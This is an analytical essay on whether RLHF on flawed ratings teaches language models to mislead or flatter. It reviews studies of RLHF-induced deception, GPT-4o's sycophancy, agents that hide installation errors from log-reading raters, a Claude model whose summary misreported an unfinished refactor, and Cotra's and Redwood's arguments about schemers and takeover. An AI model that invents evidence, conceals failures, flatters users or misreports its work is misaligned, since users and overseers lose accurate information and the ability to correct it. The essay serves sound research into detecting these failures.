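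People and models seem to share some mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet and the unassisted raters were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were independent. Part of that overlap must come from items that are hard for everyone, and some may come from wrong reference labels. But on many other items only one of them was wrong, so the other could have corrected the mistake.

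Deciding which source to trust has been harder. A model's confidence was a useful guide in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, but Shi and colleagues found no rule for choosing between sources that recovered much of the possible gain. Rao and Callison-Burch passed cases to language models whenever the cheap judge had low confidence. Even when they set the threshold using the correct answers, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

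Search results, running code and an independently worked solution are better guides because they add information that neither rater got from reading the answers. Skywork's human raters were most useful when they had such tools, and Zhou's judge became reliable once it had solved the problem itself. Without such a check, when a confident falsehood convinces both the crowdworker and the AI judge, the lab sees no disagreement to investigate.

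## Do models trained on flawed ratings learn to mislead or flatter?

Biased ratings do harm when a policy is trained on them. The rubric experiments trained policies, but AI judges decided whether the answers had become worse. There is much less evidence about how such training affects people's judgment. The best-known experiment on that question had serious flaws in its set-up, and the best-known failure in a deployed model seems to have come partly from users' ratings, not paid raters'.

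### Can people still catch the mistakes after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write Python programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People without a time limit had already established the right answers. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

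During training, the policy never saw these raters' verdicts. The researchers used three cheaper substitutes:

- For reading, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.
- A second reading reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 if it didn't.

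The two-test programming reward imitates how raters checked programs in a pilot study. They ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated with the reward at 0.59, almost as strongly as with one another (0.63), but with real correctness at only 0.49.

The reading raters were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The programming raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Both groups had more relevant skills than typical crowdworkers, and they earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question). But the reading raters had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The programming raters had ten minutes per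 question and could run the code.

Training made the models only slightly more accurate, if at all, but raters approved their outputs more often:

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
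| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline figures, increases of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming, come from the last row. That row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increases.

Guessing between the two possible answers would make a rater wrong half the time. The reading raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and after RLHF with the first reward model, they did worse than guessing.

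Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models fooled people. The reading model made up more plausible evidence, such as invented economic statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so they weren't making less effort.

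As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. So whether reinforcement learning makes mistakes more convincing depends on what the reward can detect.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran this experiment, intending to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the trained reading model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the original team's model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

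The critics found two likely reasons in the code. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it rated 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have identified it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

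Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. They define reward hacking as rising reward combined with falling accuracy, and by that definition it disappeared.

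An appendix describes the repaired run differently, with accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a start at 36% suggests that many early responses contained no usable answer. The critics mention that the model had to learn the right output format and sometimes ran out of space before answering. Part of the gain may therefore come from completing responses in the right format. But a model that only guessed would still score about 50% with perfect formatting, so to reach 70% it must also have learned to use the passages.

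Another of the critics' tests complicates their explanation. They kept the newer model and their other changes, but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so there was no reward hacking by their definition. If missing passages were the whole cause, as they state elsewhere, reward hacking should have returned. The reward still rose while accuracy hardly moved, which looks a lot like the pattern Wen and colleagues reported. The critics didn't repeat the human study in any setting, so we don't know whether this model's arguments would have fooled people.

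The critics also found a smaller problem with the programming task. The code limited prompts and the model's programs to 384 tokens each. The prompt limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the program limit may have encouraged dense code, which raters find harder to check. The critics didn't retrain the programming model.

### Which points each side wins

The original team replied that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long source. It added that earlier research had also given judges less information than the model they were judging, and that popular training software often truncates text. It accepted that frontier labs may have enough computing power to avoid truncation, but argued that many other companies may not.

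A contractor who judges a summary of a 200-page contract won't read all of it, so the reward model trained on that contractor's ratings will learn partly from impressions. But even a rater with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model in this experiment had nothing to search. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier research had other sources of information.

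Raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy couldn't read the passage. The critics are right on this point, because a lab that trains a model to answer questions about documents will let it read them. The 2024 paper presented its pipeline as standard practice and mentioned neither omission, so the 24.1 points shouldn't be used to estimate what happens at a frontier lab.

The programming result holds up better. Most prompts were complete, and the reward was based on how real raters checked programs. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten student raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but the sample is small and the result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

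Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from user feedback. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strongly the incentive affects a model trained on paid raters' judgments.

Their repaired run also leaves open whether the remaining wrong answers became harder to catch. Accuracy figures alone can't rule this out, because a model can give fewer wrong answers while each one becomes harder to catch. Suppose a model started with 510 wrong answers per 1,000 and raters accepted 46.7% of them, as in the original study, or about 238. If training reduced the wrong answers to 280 but raised the acceptance rate to 70.2%, raters would accept about 197. Users would be better off overall, but raters would be much more likely to miss the mistake in any given wrong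 answer.

Neither side tested the setup most like a frontier lab's, where the policy has all the relevant information and the rater doesn't. In the original experiment, both usually lacked it, and in the repaired one, both had it. At a lab, a coding model may have read an entire codebase when the rater has looked at one file. Such a policy could earn reward by being right, if true answers come with better evidence and so sound more convincing on average. But it could also learn when a false answer would earn just as much reward. Researchers could probably test this with one change to the critics' code, giving the full passage only to the policy, but they would then need human raters to judge the outputs.

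### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a deployed model that learned to please people too much. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, reached all users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

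The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training combines two rewards, $R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2$, where $R_1$ is the primary signal and $R_2$ is the thumbs signal. A candid reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on $R_1$ but loses by 2 points on $R_2$. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, so the policy would learn to flatter even though neither group of raters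 had changed its ratings.

We can't predict what a model will learn from a study of one group of raters unless we also know how much weight their ratings get in training and what the other signals reward. Lambert (2025) guesses in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. Lambert also argues that when training combines several rewards, the policy improves on the simplest one first.

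OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no sign of a problem. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

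The good A/B results should have counted for less, because the tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on that feedback. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

This episode gives both sides of the dispute about crowdworkers some support. OpenAI's primary signal had been restraining sycophancy, which suggests that a lab's pipeline can correct a known bias. But the restraint seems to have been fragile, and most of the checks didn't reveal when it failed. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal consisted of, so we can't tell whether the restraint came from expert contractors, written guidelines or an AI judge. The thumbs reward is a plausible cause of the failure, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without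 that reward, so we don't know how much it contributed.

### Why users' ratings differ from paid raters'

A user who clicks thumbs-up is usually judging an answer to their own question. Users know what they meant and may later find out whether the advice worked, while InstructGPT's contractors had to guess at both. But users may also hold a mistaken belief that a good answer would correct, or hope to hear that they made the right decision. They get no instructions from the lab and don't have to rate every answer, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up at all.

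Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who said it is an important and understudied question whether ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt or from someone else. Lambert thinks sycophancy probably results when people rate responses to their own prompts. This would limit what the crowdworker studies can show in either direction. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, had no belief of their own to defend.

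*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The team used an AI grader to score how far answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user's claims. For each group of claims, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

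| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Users | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data from 2022, favoured agreement slightly more overall than Chatbot Arena's users did. But much of their preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is usually right. Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. On such claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement only a little, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers.

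In the two older datasets, as the consequences of a claim went from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers playing a user may become more careful when a question is serious, while people with a real problem may want reassurance. This explanation is speculative, but if correct, it would be a good reason not to treat either group as a substitute for the other.

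These comparisons can't isolate the effect of who did the rating, because the three groups judged different prompts and answers under different instructions. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model may also have been better in other ways. The figures for particular kinds of claim may rest on as few as about 100 comparisons, the paper's minimum. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a simpler yes-or-no measure of inappropriate agreement, preferred answers were only slightly more likely to show it. They conclude that human ratings don't consistently teach flattery, but can do so for particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions.

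### Flattery that doesn't come from ratings

Better raters can only remove the sycophancy that raters cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to find out where sycophancy starts. They tested 13 versions of small open models, from before any fine-tuning to the final release, and found two behaviours with different origins.

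The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model, trained only to predict text, already gave such claims some weight, and gave more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. Raters can't have caused that. (It isn't always a fault either, since a professor's opinion is often good evidence.)

The second behaviour is giving in when challenged. After the model answered, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers. Every fine-tuned version changed correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally confident at first.

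Some of the fine-tuned versions had learned only from example answers and not yet from any comparisons, so this second behaviour, giving in, begins before preference training in at least some models. Raters could still be an indirect cause if the example answers came from models trained on ratings. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in frontier models.

A deployed model can also become more agreeable without any new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Adding conversations with a different invented user also raised it. This fits OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

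Rubrics can add to the problem. In the same paper, the researchers searched thousands of values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and selected 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreeable answers. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values led to 3 points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the problem comes from particular criteria rather than rubrics in general.

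### How sycophantic are current models?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes in its references that OpenAI later also used a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. But the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's new default models, gives no sycophancy score. OpenAI may well run such tests without publishing the results.

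The August document describes another conflict between tests, this time of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, in which an AI played a difficult user, but an online experiment with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. Both results may be accurate, since the simulation was deliberately hard. In 2025, however, good results from users had led the company to discount the warning that turned out to be right.

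Outside researchers have also found that sycophancy persists. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks, and its average ratings indicated flattery and excessive agreement. The published averages combine the two models, so readers can't tell how much GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o.

The most detailed figures from a lab are in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

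The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. A rater reading that conversation couldn't check the story either, so even a careful expert might approve the answer.

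The spirituality figure may partly reflect how Anthropic defined sycophancy. ThePrint reports that Claude sometimes played a fortune teller and gave users the tarot or astrology predictions they hoped for. Some of those users presumably wanted a performance. Anthropic worked on relationships first because spirituality made up less than 5% of the guidance conversations.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. This resembles how models gave in to users in the study by Yao and colleagues, but the Claude figures come from real conversations, and users who push back may also bring harder problems. Anthropic attributes the effect partly to training Claude to be helpful and empathetic.

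To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic created artificial relationship conversations in which users push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's constitution. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas. This is encouraging evidence for AI feedback with explicit principles, because the AI evaluators that preferred flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment had none.

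The halving is a less certain measure of the new training's effect. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models and that it had no comparison model without the new data. The test also used conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic. If Opus 4.6 was one of them, this selection would make it look more sycophantic than it usually was. Claude models graded both the training replies and the original conversations, so flattery that Claude doesn't recognise could survive the training and be missed in the figures. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

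A model that flatters less can be worse in other ways. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A grader that checks only for flattery would not mark those responses down.

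## Do better pipelines shrink the errors or move them out of sight?

Both can happen at once. Suppose a lab could learn the truth about 1,000 ratings from each of two pipelines. The numbers are invented:

| | Crowdworkers | Expert pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the lab's audit would find | 150 | 10 |
| Hidden errors, which the audit would miss | 50 | 50 |
| All errors | 200 | 60 |
| Hidden share of all errors | 25% | 83% |

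The expert pipeline makes 70% fewer errors, but the lab can't see most of the errors that remain. The lab would also overestimate the improvement, because the error rate in its audit falls by 93%, from 15% to 1%.

The hidden share can be misleading too. If the experts had also cut the hidden errors from 50 to 20, the hidden share would still have risen to 67%, even though both kinds of error had become rarer. The number of hidden errors and whether a policy can predict where they will occur both matter more for training than the hidden share.

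The example assumes that the new pipeline leaves the hidden errors unchanged. An expert with a search engine would fix some of them, but other changes could add new ones. Shi and colleagues' assisted raters, for example, stopped correcting a model's mistakes, and a rubric might have no item for a dangerous dose.

### What selection does to rare errors

Training can reward hidden errors far more often than they occur in a random sample of answers. Suppose that a policy writes $n$ candidate answers to each prompt, and training reinforces only the one with the highest rating. (Real training usually reinforces answers by degrees, so this is a simplification.) If a share $p$ of candidates contain a hidden error, and those candidates always outscore the sound ones, the winner contains a hidden error with probability

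$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 16 candidates and hidden errors in 5% of them, the winner has a hidden error 56% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1% lowers this to 15%. But if the lab then samples 64 candidates instead of 16, the figure rises back to 47%, so stronger selection can undo most of the benefit of a much better pipeline.

For most errors, though, the assumption that these answers always win is too strong. If raters miss a mistake, they judge the answer as if it were sound, and they may still prefer a sound answer that is clearer or better supported. The table adds two weaker assumptions. In the middle column, the ratings of sound answers follow a normal distribution, and a hidden error raises an answer's rating by one standard deviation on average. In the last column, a hidden error doesn't affect the rating.

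| | Always wins | Adds one standard deviation | Adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of candidates, best of 16 | 56% | 19% | 5% |
| 1% of candidates, best of 16 | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 1% of candidates, best of 64 | 47% | 7% | 1% |

Selection therefore concentrates only the errors that raise the rating. A wrong date that nobody notices probably adds nothing to the rating, but an invented source may make an argument look better supported, and a false claim to have tested some code may make the code look more reliable. To judge how worried to be, a lab should find out which of its hidden errors raise ratings, because their overall frequency doesn't show this.

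Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post, informally describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. Runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to AI reviewers. The researcher also thought cheating was more common when more computing power was spent on a task through methods such as best-of-k, which keep the best of several attempts, as one would expect if cheating raises the score. But these are one person's impressions of unusually hard tasks, the models may simply cheat more on larger tasks, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

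One of the post's examples shows how an error can stay hidden. The researcher asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could handle several operations at once and interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its summary described the work as an "additive approach". When the researcher asked whether it had actually made the change, it replied that it hadn't. Some hidden errors are hard to find, but others, like this one, can be found by asking a direct question.

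### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters often see only a log or final report of a model's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the behaviour that training on such ratings favours.

In their model, a rater looks at the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the log by how good those events would be on average. Ordinary RLHF treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore learns a reward for how good the policy's work looks, which can differ from how good it is. Call a policy's average true value $J$ and its average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate its work, counting zero when they don't, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then

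$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

If the best policy does not look best, the policy that does has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so the right side must be too. This means that raters overestimate that policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the policy gets a better rating by making its work look better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up some real value to make its good work visible. Neither requires the policy to intend anything. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is, which depends on the task and on what raters believe about what they can't see.

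In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. It can try openly, try with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip the installation. The rater sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

The following payoffs are invented. A successful installation is worth 10, skipping is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know about it. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log always shows a success. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log shows neither a success nor a failure.

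| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value at 25% suspicion | Apparent value at 75% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 | −6 |

At 25% suspicion, the rater values a silent log at −2 and a visible error at −4, so training favours hiding errors. At 75% suspicion, the value of a silent log falls to −6, so training favours showing errors. The switch comes at 50%, where both get the same rating.

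Expertise helps here because an engineer who knows that a policy can hide errors would be more suspicious of a log that shows none. That suspicion would be enough to change what the policy learns. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, which used payoffs they chose, the policy switched to showing errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem in their second example, in which the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library. By default, the log is empty whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips the installation. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, but the rater would rather not read the output. A suspicious rater teaches the agent to produce long logs anyway, which is overjustification. If the rater is trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, because a real attempt sometimes produces an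 error message and skipping never does. As long as the rater prefers an empty log to an error, no level of trust makes installing with default logging score best, even though it is the best choice.

Reading that log more carefully won't help an expert, because the same log can result from doing the work or from skipping it. The expert needs other information, such as whether NumPy is on the machine. An experienced programmer is more likely than a crowdworker to think of checking this, but can't check it if the pipeline shows only the log.

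A lab could also try to correct for what its raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated rater's beliefs into the training method, the method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The method can't always work, because ratings determine only an average value for outcomes that look the same. For example, a rater might think a successful CUDA installation is equally likely to have suppressed errors or not, and value such installations at 10 on average. That average fits a value of 10 for both kinds, but it also fits 0 for installations that didn't suppress errors and 20 for those that did. A policy trained on the second pair of values would learn to suppress errors, and no number of additional ratings could rule that pair out.

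These examples have a handful of possible actions and a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers know exactly. Nobody could write down a real contractor's beliefs about a log of several thousand lines. The paper also shows that raters' average errors would disappear if they knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but a lab could get part of the benefit by auditing a sample of silent logs and telling raters how many concealed a failure. It would have to repeat the audit as the policy changed.

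### Can checking keep pace?

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considers what would happen if a company hired more thoughtful and better-informed raters and gave them longer to think. Cotra expects this and similar simple measures to remove most everyday misbehaviour. In Cotra's account, better pipelines could appear to work, producing a model that passes every safety test its developers can devise.

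Cotra's argument is about the cases that better raters still get wrong. Suppose one model is always honest, and another is honest except when it can tell that a falsehood will get a better rating. The second model scores higher if training contains even a few such cases, and the two tie if it contains none. Better raters make these cases rarer and harder to recognise, but they never give the honest model an advantage. Cotra's examples include harms that people tend to underestimate, such as a small risk of disaster or damage spread thinly over many people. A company might reward a model for making its supply chain more efficient without noticing that the chain had become more likely to break in a rare crisis. A logistics expert could easily miss this too, since the day-to-day results wouldn't reveal it.

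The argument depends on some strong assumptions. Cotra imagines a model that can automate scientific research and understands its raters' psychology in detail, and a company that makes only basic safety efforts. The post sets aside more advanced oversight methods that would reliably keep up with the model. Training also doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. If dishonesty increases reward in only 5 of 100,000 episodes, the gain may be too small to shape what the model generally aims at. Cotra replies that it would be risky to rely on training that is powerful enough to produce such a model but misses a strategy that consistently gets more reward. That reply is convincing when opportunities for rewarded dishonesty are common, but less so when they are very rare, and nobody knows how common they must be to shape the model's aims.

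Jan Leike made the best-known case for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike argues that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Comparing two phones is easier than building one, and companies can judge employees' work in much less time than it took to do. If this also holds for AI outputs, people with AI assistance can supervise models on tasks that neither could do alone. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies this to code. A person may struggle to find a subtle bug in a large program, but can check it much more easily once a model has pointed it out.

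One of Leike's examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, but they would agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a quarter of papers at random. Some of their agreement may also come from admiring the same polished but mistaken papers. Still, reviewers learn something real about a paper in a small fraction of the time it took to write.

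The principle is probably true of most tasks, but it doesn't answer Cotra. Checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard for the rater, and training selects for answers the rater misjudges. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements. Buyers can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products are often widespread. Leike also warns that answers designed to fool a checker may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and that models will at some point learn to fool their human raters.

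By January 2026, when *Alignment is not solved* came out, Leike was at Anthropic and had better evidence. Anthropic was using one AI agent to try to provoke misbehaviour in a model and another model to judge the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's had improved too. Leike reports that simple changes to the training data were very effective. After one such change, a kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail fell to essentially zero in the tests.

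This is strong evidence that labs can remove the problems they find, but weaker evidence about hidden errors, because a test like this can only count misbehaviour that the agent provokes and the judge recognises. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on difficult tasks without clear right answers and hadn't made much progress. He writes that developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. One reader of the post objected that if closely related models do most of the research, they will share subtle errors of judgment, with no independent group to catch them. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across models, which is consistent with this objection.

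Redwood Research's post is much more pessimistic about current models but makes a similar distinction. It gives about a 70% chance that the particular problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, relative to what models can do by then, and about a 45% chance that they will virtually disappear. But it says similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

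The post also examines whether AI assistance can keep pace. A separate AI reviewer usually gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work. The researcher put considerable effort into designing prompts and checks, which solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. But reviewers often missed cheating unless they were told to look for that particular kind. They also seemed to judge projects less well when the agents had already been improving their work in response to similar reviews. If that impression is right, optimising work against one check makes similar checks less useful, even if the lab keeps the final check separate.

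Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in June 2026 that arguments like Cotra's don't persuade him that misalignment is likely. He thinks inaccurate feedback could teach deception, but because training episodes are fairly short, he would expect models to learn to grab short-term reward and not to develop ambitious long-term goals. This is a reason to doubt a takeover, but not to expect fewer hidden errors, since a model that grabs short-term reward would exploit them too. According to Wiblin's summary, the interview also covers why current success isn't strong evidence about superhuman systems. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement doesn't match the higher stakes.

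Cotra has become more hopeful about AI assistance. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra was "fairly optimistic" about using early, highly capable systems to help align and control the next generation. Cotra's main worry was that the period in which such systems are useful but not yet uncontrollable might last only a year or so.

### What remains for a policy that games its training

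In the invented audit, there are 200 cases out of 1,000 for the crowdworkers, and 60 for the experts, where a policy that aims at the rating and can predict every error behaves differently from one that aims at the right answer. The expert pipeline therefore gives the rating-seeking policy less extra reward, which should make training less likely to produce it.

But the lab could have noticed the problem in the 140 cases that disappear. If it corrected every error its audit could find, both pipelines would have the same 50 left. In those 50, the policy that aims at the rating still earns more reward, and nobody corrects the rating.

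Errors are also harder to detect in the better pipeline. Suppose the lab audits a random sample of 50 of the 1,000 ratings. With the crowdworkers, it is almost certain to find at least one error. With the experts, it has only about a 40% chance, so it will usually find none and may conclude that the feedback is clean. Auditing more ratings as raters improve would address this, but a lab may be reluctant to pay for larger audits when its current ones keep finding no errors.

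Redwood Research describes a similar effect in how companies choose training methods. Companies favour methods whose models behave well in tests and in use. If some models earn reward by gaming their training, this choice favours the ones whose gaming doesn't show up elsewhere. One such model is a schemer, which behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Redwood stresses that other kinds of model would also fit, and suspects that current models' behaviour comes from a mixture of learned habits rather than a coherent goal.

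Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which is self-described speculation, lists some other possible motives. A model might want a high reward in the current episode, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it. Researchers can't distinguish these motives using ratings, so they would have to look at behaviour in situations where the motives lead to different choices.

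Training sometimes exposes an error by exaggerating it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. A reward model that OpenAI had created to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The policy learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its outputs to train later models, which spread the habit. The small error in the reward model became obvious to ordinary users because anyone could recognise it, but a tendency to understate a drug's risks could spread the same way without any user finding it odd.

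### How to measure the errors nobody sees

In a 2022 post, Leike proposed deliberately changing answers and testing how often raters can tell the better version from the worse one. OpenAI later did something similar with the bugs it planted to test CriticGPT. The results can be used to estimate roughly how many errors raters miss. If they catch 80% of planted errors and also find 40 natural ones, there were probably about 50 natural errors, 10 of which they missed.

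This works only if planted errors are as easy to catch as natural ones. If natural errors are harder to catch, the estimate will be too low. People can plant only errors they have thought of, but a policy may make errors that nobody has thought of. A lab could make the test more realistic by planting errors the policy once made that earned high ratings and were discovered only later. If better raters caught more of the obvious planted errors but no more of the policy's past errors, that would be good evidence that the pipeline was moving errors out of sight.

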